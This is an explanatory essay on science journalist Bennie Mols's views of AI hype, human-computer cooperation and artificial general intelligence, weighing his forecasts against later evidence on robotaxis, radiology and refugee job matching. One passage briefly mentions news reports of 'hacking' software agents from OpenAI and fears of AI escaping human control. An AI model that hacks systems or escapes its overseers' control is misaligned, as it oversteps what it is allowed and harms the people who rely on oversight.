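# Bennie Mols on AI hype, artificial general intelligence and the limits of AI

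## Who Bennie Mols is and how he sees humans and computers

Bennie Mols is a Dutch science journalist, author and speaker who lives in Amsterdam and has reported on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2010. AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that humans need intelligence to do. Most of his work on AI is about what human and machine intelligence each do well, where people overrate the machines, and how the two can best work together.

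Mols says on his blog that he has degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in physics. *Bennie Mols*, an entry on the journalists' portfolio site Journa, lists among his clients the newspaper NRC, the engineering magazine De Ingenieur, the broadcasting guide VPRO Gids and the popular science magazine KIJK. He also writes in English for ACM News, the news service of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.

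According to Science Media Hub's profile page, *Bennie Mols*, he has written twelve books. *Opgelost* ("Solved", 2006) is about applications of mathematics and computer science, and *Turings tango* (2012) is about AI. He co-wrote the interview collection *Robotics for Future Presidents* (2016) with Bram Vermeer and Bas den Hond, and *Hallo robot* (2017, English edition 2018) with Nieske Vergunst. *Slim, slimmer, slimst* ("Smart, Smarter, Smartest", 2023) is a pocket book on AI.

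### His own views and other people's

Mols states his own opinions in his books, columns and opinion pieces. Most of his articles for NRC and ACM News report other people's opinions, which are easy to mistake for his. In *Terwijl het Westen zich zorgen maakt over AI* ("While the West Worries about AI"), an NRC interview by Mols (2026), the digital anthropologist Payal Arora observes that people in the global South treat AI as a tool that simply works. In December 2025 he wrote for the ACM about Sanjeev Arora, a Princeton computer scientist who expects mathematics to be the first field to show evidence of superintelligence.

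Some pieces combine Mols's own views with those of others. In a November 2024 article on AI in hospitals, written for an innovation hub of the University of Amsterdam, he opens with his own verdict on a failed prediction about radiologists and then presents the views of three researchers from that university. It also matters who paid for the work. The robotics institute of Delft University of Technology commissioned *Robotics for Future Presidents*, which includes the institute's own view of what it can contribute to the field.

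Mols wrote an opinion piece in September 2026, after news reports about "hacking" software agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Baijens (2026) published its opening in *De goocheltruc van het AI-doemdenken* ("The Conjuring Trick of AI Doom-Thinking"). Mols, who has insisted for years that AI is human work, argued that the fear of AI escaping human control draws attention away from the people, organisations and companies that decide what AI can and may do.

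### The basic terms

In a June 2024 guide to AI news for fellow science journalists, Mols divides AI roughly into two branches. Machine reasoning processes symbols according to logical rules. It suits problems that people can express as rules, such as solving a logic puzzle or planning a route. Machine learning finds patterns in examples. It suits problems that are hard to put into rules but have many examples, such as recognising a face or a spoken word.

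Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks. These networks consist of dozens of stacked layers of simple computing units loosely modelled on brain cells. A large language model is an AI model trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots like ChatGPT are built on these models.

Narrow AI is built for one specialised task, such as playing chess or recognising handwritten digits. In 2024, Mols defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He also complained that human intelligence is only one possible form of intelligence and not really "general", and that AGI is simply what the field had been after from the beginning. In his view, the term became popular mostly because of fear of superhuman intelligence.

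In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test as a practical way to decide whether a machine can think. A judge chats by keyboard with a human and a machine without knowing which is which. Turing held that if judges cannot reliably tell them apart, it is fair to say that the machine thinks. In *Turings tango*, Mols (2012) explains that judges who can only guess will be wrong half the time, but that Turing required only thirty per cent of judges to take the machine for the human after five minutes. Mols remarks that this is not a strict requirement.

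### From the Turing test to the Turing Tango

*Turings tango* came out in March 2012, the centenary year of Turing's birth. Its subtitle translates as "why humans remain the computer's boss". Mols wanted to find out what had become of Turing's dream of a thinking machine, and he built the story around Turing's life and work.

Mols begins with February 2011, when Watson, an IBM supercomputer, beat Ken Jennings at the American television quiz Jeopardy, which Jennings had once won 74 times in a row. Mols found this more astonishing than the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, whereas Jeopardy clues are full of humour, irony and metaphor. But both machines won by brute calculation, and neither understood its game as its human opponent did.

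Mols explains the difference by the brain's purpose. The brain is a living organ that evolved over hundreds of millions of years to keep a body alive in an uncertain, changing world and to let it reproduce. It must constantly work out how the body should respond to its surroundings, so seeing, hearing, smelling, feeling and tasting are essential to it. Mols wrote that computers of 2012 could do none of this and that even the best robots were clumsy at it. The brain is also good at learning new knowledge and skills, and superb at recognising patterns such as your mother's face or the sound of a police siren.

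A computer, by contrast, is a lifeless machine that runs on logic. It calculates extremely fast, stores enormous amounts of data and never tires. Mols judged that it came nowhere near a human in learning and pattern recognition. So the two complement each other, since each is good at what the other does badly.

If that is right, it is odd to want a machine that imitates a human. By 2012, AI had extended human intelligence rather than replaced it, with search engines, spam filters, spelling checkers and route planners, and with automatic pilots that land aircraft while human pilots watch. Mols therefore proposed to drop the Turing test's question of when we can say that a computer thinks, and to ask instead which combination of human and computer works best. He called this the Turing Tango, and summed it up with the slogan "Farewell Turing Test - Welcome Turing Tango!" in *2012*, an English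 announcement of the book (Mols, 2011).

Mols's conclusion that brains and computers have opposite strengths does not follow from the fact that they work differently. Watson worked nothing like Jennings and still beat him at a game of language and general knowledge. To support his conclusion, Mols had to rely on the record of what computers could and could not do up to 2012.

Mols later renamed the idea but hardly changed it. Mols (2019) called it hybrid intelligence in *Slim, slimmer, slimst*, a magazine column whose title he reused for the 2023 book. Mols (2021) preferred "human plus machine" to "human versus machine" for many applications in *The role of humans in the digital society*, a chapter he wrote with Professor Virginia Dignum.

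What counts as a good tango? In the last chapter of the 2012 book, which he put online in English in March 2013, Mols sets out five observations that should guide the design:

- Humans are physical and social beings, so their intelligence is above all social and emotional, and rooted in a body.
- Evolution has tied humans to the nature around them, and real nature seems to do them more good than a simulation of it.
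- Humans have always made tools, so it makes no sense to reject technology as unnatural.
- AI is spreading through everyday technology.
- AI is different from human intelligence.

Mols therefore thinks that machines should adapt to people, as a well-made hammer fits the hand. His good examples are a robot vehicle on Mars, Google's search engine, car navigation and the autopilot. His bad examples are robot animals for lonely old people, such as Paro, a furry baby seal that cost six thousand dollars, and iCat, a talking cat made by Philips. He describes a scene from a Dutch documentary in which an old woman in a nursing home cannot hear the iCat properly and asks it to speak up. The robot answers, in the same monotonous voice, that it does not understand her. She needed attention, and Mols thought that machines could offer only the illusion of it. Robots would, however, have been a great help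 after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, but there were none for the first four weeks.

The autopilot, one of his good examples, is also his clearest example of a human and a computer working badly together. In a column he read at a debate in Amsterdam in April 2015, Mols described the crash of a Turkish Airlines aircraft near Schiphol in February 2009. At six hundred metres, the altimeter suddenly showed minus two. The automatic system responded as if the aircraft had landed and cut the engine power. The pilots understood the mistake too late, and nine people died. Mols called this the automation paradox. The more people automate, the more depends on the human who has to step in when the machine makes a mistake, but that human gets less practice and tends to trust the machine over common sense. His remedy was to treat humans as part of the system from the start and to switch the automation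 off now and then during training. Adding up the strengths of humans and computers is therefore not enough, because working with a computer can weaken the human's strengths.

### The same idea in 2023

*Slim, slimmer, slimst* appeared on 31 May 2023, half a year after the launch of ChatGPT. New Scientist published it in a series of books on current science, each about a hundred pages long. It covers the questions of the Turing Tango, namely where AI is better than humans, where humans are better than AI, and how they can cooperate. It also covers how AI can help people make discoveries, music, paintings and texts, and whether anyone should fear a takeover by superintelligent AI. The subtitle promises that AI will give humans a "turbo boost", which presents AI as an aid to humans.

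In October 2023 Mols made the same case in a column for iBestuur, a Dutch magazine about digital government. He began with his mother, who had dementia. He called her every morning so that she would take her heart medicine while he was on the line. He had considered buying a small talking robot to remind her instead, and could even have given it his own voice. When he asked his mother what she thought of the plan, she said nothing but pointed firmly at him.

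He preferred to keep calling too. He could hear from her voice how she was, they could chat, and for a moment she was less alone. A robot, however cleverly programmed, has no social, psychological or biological relationship with his mother and shares no experiences with her. Mols concludes more generally that AI had proved poorly suited to problems with a large moral, ethical or social component because, unlike humans, it does not have a life.

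For other problems, Mols recommends combining humans and computers, and he cites an experiment with taxi drivers in Tokyo as evidence. An AI system predicted where demand would be highest. The productivity of less experienced drivers rose by fourteen per cent, but that of very experienced drivers did not change. Mols sees this as good news because AI can narrow the gap between workers. The result fits less well with the idea that humans and computers have opposite strengths, since the system gave novices an ability that experienced drivers already had.

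His example from breast cancer screening is awkward in another way, because it shows a human working with a machine that replaced another human. Two radiologists used to judge each mammogram in Denmark, and an AI system had already taken the place of one of them.

### A list that depends on the year

The weakness of the Turing Tango is that it relies on a division of strengths between humans and computers that can change as computers improve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this point to Mols before the book came out. At a conference in New York in 2011, Mols argued to him that human intelligence will always stay out of computers' reach because they have no apes among their ancestors. Kurzweil replied that computers descend from people, who descend from apes, and that "our computers are catching up on those areas where we are now better". To his credit, Mols printed the reply in his final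 chapter, but he did not address it there.

Kurzweil was soon proved right about pattern recognition. In an April 2016 column, Mols wrote that computers had for decades been bad at learning new things by themselves, but that this was changing. He gives his fullest account in the June 2024 guide, where he recalls that in 2010 AI was mainly fundamental science with few practical uses. Google Translate and automatic image and speech recognition existed but were unreliable. The turning point came in 2012, the year of *Turings tango*, when deep learning broke through. Neural networks now had dozens of layers, up from a handful in earlier decades, which made them ideal for finding patterns in large amounts of good data. Such data were by then plentiful, so AI moved into everyday translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and later into systems such as ChatGPT that generate text, audio,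 video and computer code.

His own lists of strengths moved with the technology:

| Source | Where computers do better | Where humans do better |
|---|---|---|
| Mols, December 2011 | Memory, precision, calculating, data mining, never tiring | Learning, pattern recognition, cognition rooted in the body, social and emotional intelligence, handling ambiguity, versatility, creativity |
| Mols, November 2019 | Processing information, games such as chess and go, never tiring, sometimes a creative solution | General learning, learning from few examples, social and emotional intelligence, common sense, imagination |
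| Mols, October 2023 | Subtle patterns, consistent decisions, learning from huge amounts of data, never tiring | Everyday knowledge, cause and effect, abstraction, generalisation |

In 2011, Mols listed learning as a human strength without qualification. By 2019 he had narrowed it to learning many different things with one brain, and from few examples. By 2023 he listed recognizing subtle patterns as a machine strength. These changes don't prove that the remaining human strengths will be narrowed or moved too, but a strength's presence on the human list is weak evidence that it will stay there.

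The argument about his mother's pills differs because it does not depend on what the robot can do. Even if a machine came to judge her mood from her voice better than Mols can, it would still not be her son. But this argument does not apply to work that requires no family tie, such as reading mammograms.

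## What Mols counts as hype and how he tests a claim

Radiology is also one of Mols's standard examples of hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. He uses it in *Eerste hulp bij de duiding van AI-nieuws* ("First Aid for Interpreting AI News"), his June 2024 guide for science journalists, which begins with three predictions he calls "grootspraak" (boasting). After Watson won Jeopardy, IBM thought the machine could become a superior digital doctor with a little extra training. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted year after year that the fully self-driving car would arrive soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, predicted that AI would make human radiologists superfluous.

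### Six causes of hype

Mols attributes these predictions to two mistakes. The people who made them misjudged the world outside the laboratory, where data are rarely as clean. They also underrated human intelligence, because things that are easy for people are often hard for AI, and vice versa. TEDxDelft's *Robots have no urge to reproduce* (2012) gives an example from his talk that year. A person who finds a small piece of paper while vacuuming knows whether to save it, but a robot does not.

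The rest of the guide gives four more causes. One is that people like to extrapolate, assuming that because AI can already do one thing, it will soon do the next. Mols replies that decades of research have shown the last five to ten per cent to be the hardest part. This is a rule of thumb rather than a finding, because he doesn't say what the percentage measures. For a self-driving car, it could be miles, traffic situations or years of work.

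Experts also make bold statements outside their own field. Mols tells journalists to distrust these and check them with people who know the other field. His examples are Hinton, an AI expert, on radiologists and the physicist Stephen Hawking on AI as a danger to humanity. The cases differ slightly because only Hawking was an outsider to AI.

Money is another cause of hype. Companies have large commercial interests in AI news, and scientists who need funding often exaggerate the importance of their results. Mols leaves out the motives of journalists themselves, but the researcher Tomás Dodds discusses them in Public Tech Media Lab's *Interview with Tomás Dodds on AI hype and journalism (in Dutch)* (2026). He says journalists fear being left behind and want to stay friends with the technology sector.

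The last cause is that people confuse performance with competence. A system can score well on a test without having the general ability that the test should measure. Newspapers regularly print graphs in which AI beats "the average human" at, say, reading comprehension, but the scores often drop sharply if someone rephrases the questions slightly. Mols makes the same complaint about videos of Boston Dynamics' humanoid robots performing stunts. Viewers don't see how often the stunts go wrong, or that the robot fails when the light is dimmer or the obstacles are in different places.

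A journalist can check some of these causes on the day of the press release, for instance by rephrasing a question, but nobody can predict how long the last five per cent will take.

### Watson and the self-driving car

Mols once had hopes for Watson as well. In the 2012 talk he said it could help doctors make better diagnoses because it detects things they overlook, although the doctor would still have to draw the conclusions. This claim was weaker than IBM's and fit the Turing Tango. But Mols was also inferring from Watson's performance in a television quiz that it could be useful in a hospital, which is the kind of step his guide warns against.

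Radiologists now have roughly the kind of help he imagined, though from other systems. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that AI can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and that some systems draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu worries that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, a concern close to Mols's automation paradox.

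Mols was right about Musk on self-driving cars but then made a poor forecast of his own. He wrote in June 2024 that clever driver assistance existed but the fully self-driving car was still far away. Little more than two years later, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its driverless taxis to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's state regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (cited in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

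Mols had contrasted the self-driving car with driver assistance, and a Waymo taxi with nobody at the wheel goes well beyond assistance. He could reply that a car is only fully self-driving if it can go anywhere, whereas Waymo opens one area at a time, but his original contrast did not require that. Waymo's business has problems too, since its cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

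David Danks, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of California, San Diego, shared Mols's doubts. He told Mols in May 2023 that self-driving cars cannot reason their way out of an unusual situation as a human driver can. By September 2026, people in San Diego could order one. Danks may still be right about the reasoning, but the cars handle a great deal of city traffic.

### Hinton and the radiologists

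In his November 2024 article on AI in hospitals, Mols returned to Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would "obviously" do better than radiologists in five years. Mols answered that no radiologist had become obsolete and that there was a shortage of them. He wrote that Hinton may know all about deep learning but knows little about medicine.

Mols ends the quotation too early, leaving out what The New Republic printed next: "It might be 10 years." In November 2024 that longer deadline was still about two years away. It has now passed, and the employment figures support Mols. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (July 2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about ten per cent in ten years. Employers had 7,469 open vacancies in May 2026, and the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.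 Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds a shortage of about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists, who make the scans and do not interpret them, so the shortage has little bearing on what Hinton said.

Jobs may not be the right measure of Hinton's prediction. Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Only the forecast lay within Hinton's expertise. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. Mols treats the forecast and the advice as one claim, which makes it easier to refute.

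The evidence on image analysis alone is mixed. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But according to Slashdot's summary of her article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), models can lose up to twenty percentage points of accuracy when they move to another hospital. Mols had this gap between laboratory and real-world performance in mind. Hoel Kervadec, who studies medical imaging at the University of Amsterdam, gave him some reasons for it. Radiologists disagree about what is tumour tissue, so the labels from which an AI system learns are partly subjective. Hospitals also have far more scans of healthy people than of sick ones, and they use different scanners.

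Radiologists have also kept their jobs for reasons unrelated to how well AI reads scans. By Mousa's figures, reading images takes up only 36 per cent of their working time. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI system missed a diagnosis. Radiologists would therefore have kept their jobs for some time even if Hinton had been entirely right about AI's ability to read images.

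Mols prefers the view of the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, whom he quotes in the guide, that AI will not replace radiologists, but radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. There is little sign of this so far either. Only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI in 2025, and with thousands of vacancies, the others are in little danger of being replaced. Langlotz has since pointed out, in Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, that even a system that is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a human would not.

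### Marcus's six questions

For testing a new claim, Mols recommends six questions by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype. They come from Marcus's *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay adapted from the 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. In shortened form they are:

1. What did the AI system actually do?
2. How general is the result?
3. Is there a demo where people can try their own examples?
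4. If the system is better than humans, which humans, and how much better?
5. How far does success at this task take us towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is the system? Would it work with other data without massive retraining?

Marcus illustrates the questions with a Microsoft system that, according to headlines, read better than humans. Suppose a text says who went for a walk, that Alexander pointed out a cat to Chloe, and that she went to pet it. The system could answer questions whose answers were stated in the text, such as who went for a walk, but it could not work out whether Chloe had seen the cat. It had highlighted the right words in an easy test, which was reported as reading.

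### A claim that Mols let through

Mols was less strict with a result he liked. In his October 2023 column for iBestuur, he wrote that AI had raised refugees' chances of finding work by forty per cent in the United States and by seventy per cent in Switzerland. He attributed the figures to a study by Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab and called it a fine example of how AI can lead to better government decisions.

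In fact, no refugee had found a job this way. The figures come from *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* by Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, published in Science in 2018. They trained a model on earlier arrivals to predict each refugee's chance of finding a job in each possible place. Because families move together, they then calculated the chance that at least one member would find work, which is one minus the product of the members' chances of not finding any. An optimisation program then assigned the families to places so as to maximise the average of these chances, without giving any place more cases than it had received in reality.

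The algorithm's gains are predictions for refugees whom the authorities had already placed. Among 919 refugees who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016, 34 per cent had work after ninety days. The model predicted 48 per cent if the algorithm had placed them, or 41 per cent more. Among 888 refugees who reached Switzerland in 2013, 15 per cent had work in the third year, against a predicted 26 per cent, or 73 per cent more. Bansak and colleagues wrote that they had not tested the algorithm prospectively and that it ideally needed a randomised trial.

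Mols was not the only one to present a projected gain as an actual one. A summary on a University of Neuchâtel website says that the algorithm of Bansak and colleagues "improved" refugees' employment prospects. Stanford University's *Using machine learning to help refugees succeed* is more careful and says that the algorithm increased "projected employment".

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, was published in September 2026. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly divided about 2,000 cases into two halves. The algorithm recommended a canton for one half, and the other half got a randomly chosen canton under identical quotas. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had produced the recommendation. Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3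 per cent of the months in their first three years. The algorithm added 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), a relative gain of about ten per cent.

The gain was about 17 per cent for refugees placed in 2022 and 2023. The researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because the algorithm had at first learned from pre-pandemic labour market data. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

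The trial was a hard test because the Swiss tool had no data on education or work experience and could use only half of the available places. Even so, ten or 17 per cent is far below seventy. It is also a good result for such a cheap tool. Bansak and colleagues assume running costs of fifty Swiss francs per adult and estimate that the state gets back about 27 times as much.

Marcus's six questions would have revealed part of the problem. Asking what the system did would have shown that it recalculated old placements. Asking which humans it beat would have shown that in Switzerland it beat none, because the authorities distributed these refugees by lot within fixed quotas. The question about robustness would have raised the possibility of a shock like the pandemic. The questions about a demo and about genuine AI don't help here, and none of the six directly addresses whether anyone observed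 the gain or only calculated it. Mols raised that issue in the next paragraph of his column, where he demanded proof that an AI system works in a real, complex organisation and is cost-effective, but he didn't apply this demand to the example he had just given.

### The opposite error

In the guide, Mols also warns against dismissing AI as hype that will blow over, an idea he calls nonsense. AI has gradually become part of computers, smartphones and digital services, and scientists increasingly use it as a research tool. He is just as firm that AGI is not near. To people who say that AI is not intelligent, he answers that they can argue for a long time about what intelligence is, but that AI undeniably does tasks for which humans need intelligence. He quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any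 more. Mols adds that people have learned to see forms of intelligence in animals and should be able to see them in computers.

Michael Biehl, professor of machine learning at the University of Groningen, takes a darker view of generative AI, which produces texts, images and video. "Sooner or later, the genAI bubble will burst," he told Vlek in October 2025 (*The GenAI-bubble will burst, but don’t give up on AI altogether*). He thinks false statements and physically impossible videos are intrinsic to these systems and that the next version will not remove them. He does not reject AI as a whole, and he fears that when the bubble bursts, the public will turn against everything called AI, including the tools for doctors that his colleagues in Groningen are developing.

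Mols published the opposite forecast in the same month. He wrote that generative AI will never go away, that it will only get better and more efficient, and that its benefits will far outweigh its drawbacks, as happened with the computer and the internet. He admits that the models make things up, but he thinks that in many everyday situations correcting an imperfect answer is quicker than searching for a perfect one.

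The two forecasts may be compatible. The internet survived the collapse of internet shares in 2000, and generative AI could likewise survive a collapse in expectations. Mols's comparison is weak evidence in any case, because he picked two technologies that succeeded.

His interview with Payal Arora, which NRC printed in January 2026, contains better material. Arora is a professor at Utrecht University who has spent more than twenty years studying how people in countries such as India, Brazil and Bangladesh use new technology. She told Mols that the real revolution is how quickly AI has become ordinary. A shopkeeper in Kigali uses it to write product information, and a student in Bengaluru uses it to translate homework. She finds that where human help is scarce, people see AI as an addition rather than a replacement. Her evidence comes from fieldwork rather than counts, and people can use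 a tool often even if it isn't good. Still, a journalist who follows only test scores and company announcements would miss this kind of success.

### Whether the checklist works in both directions

The guide's main protection against underestimating AI is a familiar saying, that people often overrate technology in the short run and underrate it in the long run. Musk's forecasts and Mols's mistake about self-driving cars both fit the saying, but it gives no dates, so nobody could have used it in June 2024 to work out whether driverless taxis in 14 cities were two years away or twenty.

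Marcus's questions give no protection against wrong claims that AI cannot do something, or won't for a long time. They are all ways of finding reasons to think less of a success, and Mols introduces them with the advice to always distrust big AI claims. Marcus's own essay shows the danger. He was fair about the Microsoft system, but he also told readers to "rest easy" because AI was further away than most people thought. Today's chatbots can easily handle the example of Chloe and the cat.

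The record of these forecasts by late 2026 suggests that Mols's causes of hype are a better guide to how slowly organisations will change than to what AI will be unable to do. Hinton's advice and the refugee estimate were wrong about what happens when AI enters a hospital or a labour market, while Mols and Marcus underestimated what the machines would soon be able to do. Musk is the exception, because he was too optimistic about the machines.

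With small changes, the same questions could also test pessimistic claims. When someone reports that an AI system failed, a reader could ask which system it was, how old it is, and whether it would still fail if the question were worded differently or put to next year's model. The claim that AGI is "far away" needs a definition and a number of years as much as the claim that it is "around the corner."

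## Why Mols rejected claims that AGI is near

Long before chatbots could hold a sensible conversation, Mols rejected claims that AGI was near. On 28 August 2010 he chatted with Ramona, a chatbot by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that took part of its knowledge from Wikipedia. Mols printed the whole exchange in *Turings tango*. A year after the chat, Kurzweil told him that computers were catching up with people.

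Ramona's replies soon showed that it was a machine. When Mols typed that he was doing "so, so", it answered "So what?" It named lasagne with in-vitro beef and cloned cheese as its favourite food, but when he asked how that tasted, it defined taste. Mols lost patience and typed that Kurzweil was "completely wrong" and overestimated present-day AI. He added that people understood far too little about the brain to build general AI, and that nobody needed it because there were enough humans on the planet. He wanted "practical AI in limited domains".

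Mols made a forecast, a claim about what building general AI requires, and a judgement about whether it is worth having. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

### What a bad chatbot could prove

Mols was right about Ramona, and he had reason to think it was typical of chatbots. Since 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner had run a yearly contest in which chatbots took the Turing test. The first winner, PC Therapist, was little more than a variant of Eliza, a 200-line program from 1966 that mostly turned the user's sentences into questions. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard professor who evaluated the first three contests, concluded that chatbots had hardly improved in 25 years.

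The same chapter gives a reason not to judge AI by its chatbots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who helped prepare the first contest, said the world's best AI laboratories had no interest in the Turing test because it was not a useful research project. He thought Loebner's rules attracted mainly amateurs with programs full of tricks. Ramona's blunders therefore showed how little such tricks could achieve, but revealed hardly anything about what the laboratories might do next.

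When Ramona said that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, Mols replied that Kurzweil overestimated "the state of present day Artificial Intelligence". That was true in 2010, but it described AI at the time, not how fast it would improve. Mols did make a loose forecast when he typed that a chatbot that could pass the Turing test was still very far off. ChatGPT came out twelve years later and doesn't stumble over "so, so".

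### Building without understanding the brain

Mols's claim about the brain has held up less well. Developers build language models without starting from a theory of how people think. They have a neural network predict the next piece of text, adjust its connections to improve its predictions, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In October 2025, Mols himself called it one of the most interesting insights of recent years that predicting words had produced skills in arithmetic, reasoning and programming that nobody had explicitly put into the model.

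The makers don't fully understand the finished model either. On its page for *Als iemand dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood*, the Dutch edition of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the bookshop Hoeksteen Boekhandel describes modern AI as something that "grows" out of billions of parameters rather than something people program. Engineers borrowed the idea of a neural network from biology, but that doesn't mean they know how the brain works.

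*Turings tango* contains the best argument against Mols on this point. He opens the chapter on Ramona with Blay Whitby's remark that artificial flight is very different from natural flight, and that artificial intelligence can likewise differ from natural intelligence and still be good. If so, an AI engineer needs to know about as much about brains as an aircraft designer does about birds. Turing even expected the understanding to come afterwards. In a line Mols put at the front of the book, he hoped that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think themselves.

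Mols could reply that language models are not general AI and that brain science will have to supply what they still lack. In October 2025 he wrote that these models had hardly any grasp of the physical world, no internal model of how the world works, and only a limited ability to plan and to reason about causes. He may be right about those abilities, but this reply is a much smaller claim than the one he made to Ramona, which also covered the ability to chat.

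### Enough humans on the planet

In the book, Mols asks why Turing wanted a machine that could do what a human can. He finds part of the answer in an old fascination with lifeless matter that comes to life, from the self-moving machines in Homer's *Iliad* to the Golem and Frankenstein's monster. The other part is that nobody knew in 1950 how the computer would develop, so an ambitious goal made sense. These reasons explain why people dream of such a machine, but they don't show that anyone has a use for it.

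Mols's objection that there are enough humans works only if general AI would just give us more of what humans already provide. Some jobs have too few people to do them. Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Mols in 2024 that hospitals are short of histopathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope. Kanoulas's company was developing software that could take over the easy cases. This is the kind of practical AI in a limited domain that Mols had asked for.

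However, the AI that Mols has since recommended most warmly works across many domains. In October 2025 he described language models as general and versatile, noted that more than seven hundred million people used ChatGPT weekly, and advised readers to embrace generative AI for what it does well. A program that can translate homework, write code and answer tax questions is useful partly because its owner doesn't have to buy a separate program for each task. This doesn't make it AGI, but it shows a demand for generality that Mols missed in 2010.

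Whether people need AGI also has little effect on when it might be built, as long as someone is willing to pay for it. According to Fortune (2025), company leaders' predictions of AGI help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The verdict of June 2024

By 2024 Mols had dropped the argument about the brain but still had a low opinion of the forecasts. In his guide for science journalists, he lists "We are close to AGI" among the myths about AI and dismisses it as "Onzin" ("Nonsense").

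Mols regards AGI as a new name for an old aim. In 1955 four American scientists proposed a summer workshop on the assumption that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, says that he coined the term "AGI" twenty years ago.

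But the aim has changed a little along with the name. The 1955 proposal covered every feature of intelligence, whereas Mols's definition of AGI requires human ability or better across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) found other definitions, ranging from human-level intelligence, or just the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy, to a new superintelligent form of life. Mols's explanation that fear made the term popular is incomplete, since Goertzel uses it with enthusiasm and companies use it to raise money.

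Mols's other complaint, that human intelligence isn't "general", has found some support. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough because AI has "jagged intelligence", strong at some things and weak at others. The superhuman mathematician that Sanjeev Arora described to Mols would be an extreme case of this, far above any human in one field without being general. Bengio still warns that AI could already have dangerous capabilities, whether or not AGI arrives.

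If intelligence is jagged, there may be no single moment at which AI becomes general, and neither "close to AGI" nor "not close to AGI" has a clear meaning. Mols therefore can't use the point only against people who say AGI is near, and would have to argue about particular abilities instead.

In the guide, Mols writes that humans have countless cognitive abilities that AI cannot come near. He repeats the human strengths from his earlier lists, such as everyday knowledge and abstraction, and adds that a brain runs on twenty watts while a supercomputer needs about a megawatt, fifty thousand times as much. This is a good argument about efficiency, but a machine that uses far more energy than a brain could still be as intelligent as a human.

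Mols also quotes the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who says that even the most advanced AI is still far from solving problems that four-year-olds solve with ease. Mols makes a similar comparison in his announcement of *Slim, slimmer, slimst*, where he writes that toddlers still beat AI at understanding what someone else wants or feels. In September 2024 he moderated a panel in Heidelberg whose title described AI as smarter than a grandmaster but more ignorant than a toddler.

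The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a machine that can do hard things can also do easy ones. It is weaker as evidence about AGI. The quotation doesn't name any of the problems, so a reader can't check whether next year's model solves them. AI also acquires abilities in a different order from children. It could play chess before it could recognise a cat, so a missing childhood skill doesn't mean that adult skills are many years away.

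His last reason is that none of the fundamental challenges of 1955 and 1956 has been fully solved. By his account, AI had made great progress in recognising images and processing language, but little in causal reasoning or thinking in concepts. "Fully solved" is a very high standard, because AGI only has to equal humans, who often misread sentences and draw wrong conclusions about causes.

The main problem with Mols's verdict is that these reasons don't match his own definition of AGI. A machine could equal or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks and still fail at something a four-year-old finds easy. Mols argues against the stronger claim that AI will soon match humans at everything, which he had much better grounds for doubting.

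### Far away or impossible

Mols called it nonsense that AGI is close, which is different from saying that nobody can build it. He may have been right in 2024 even if someone builds AGI in 2040. In the guide, he writes that AI falls far short of many human abilities, though he accepts that computers can have forms of intelligence.

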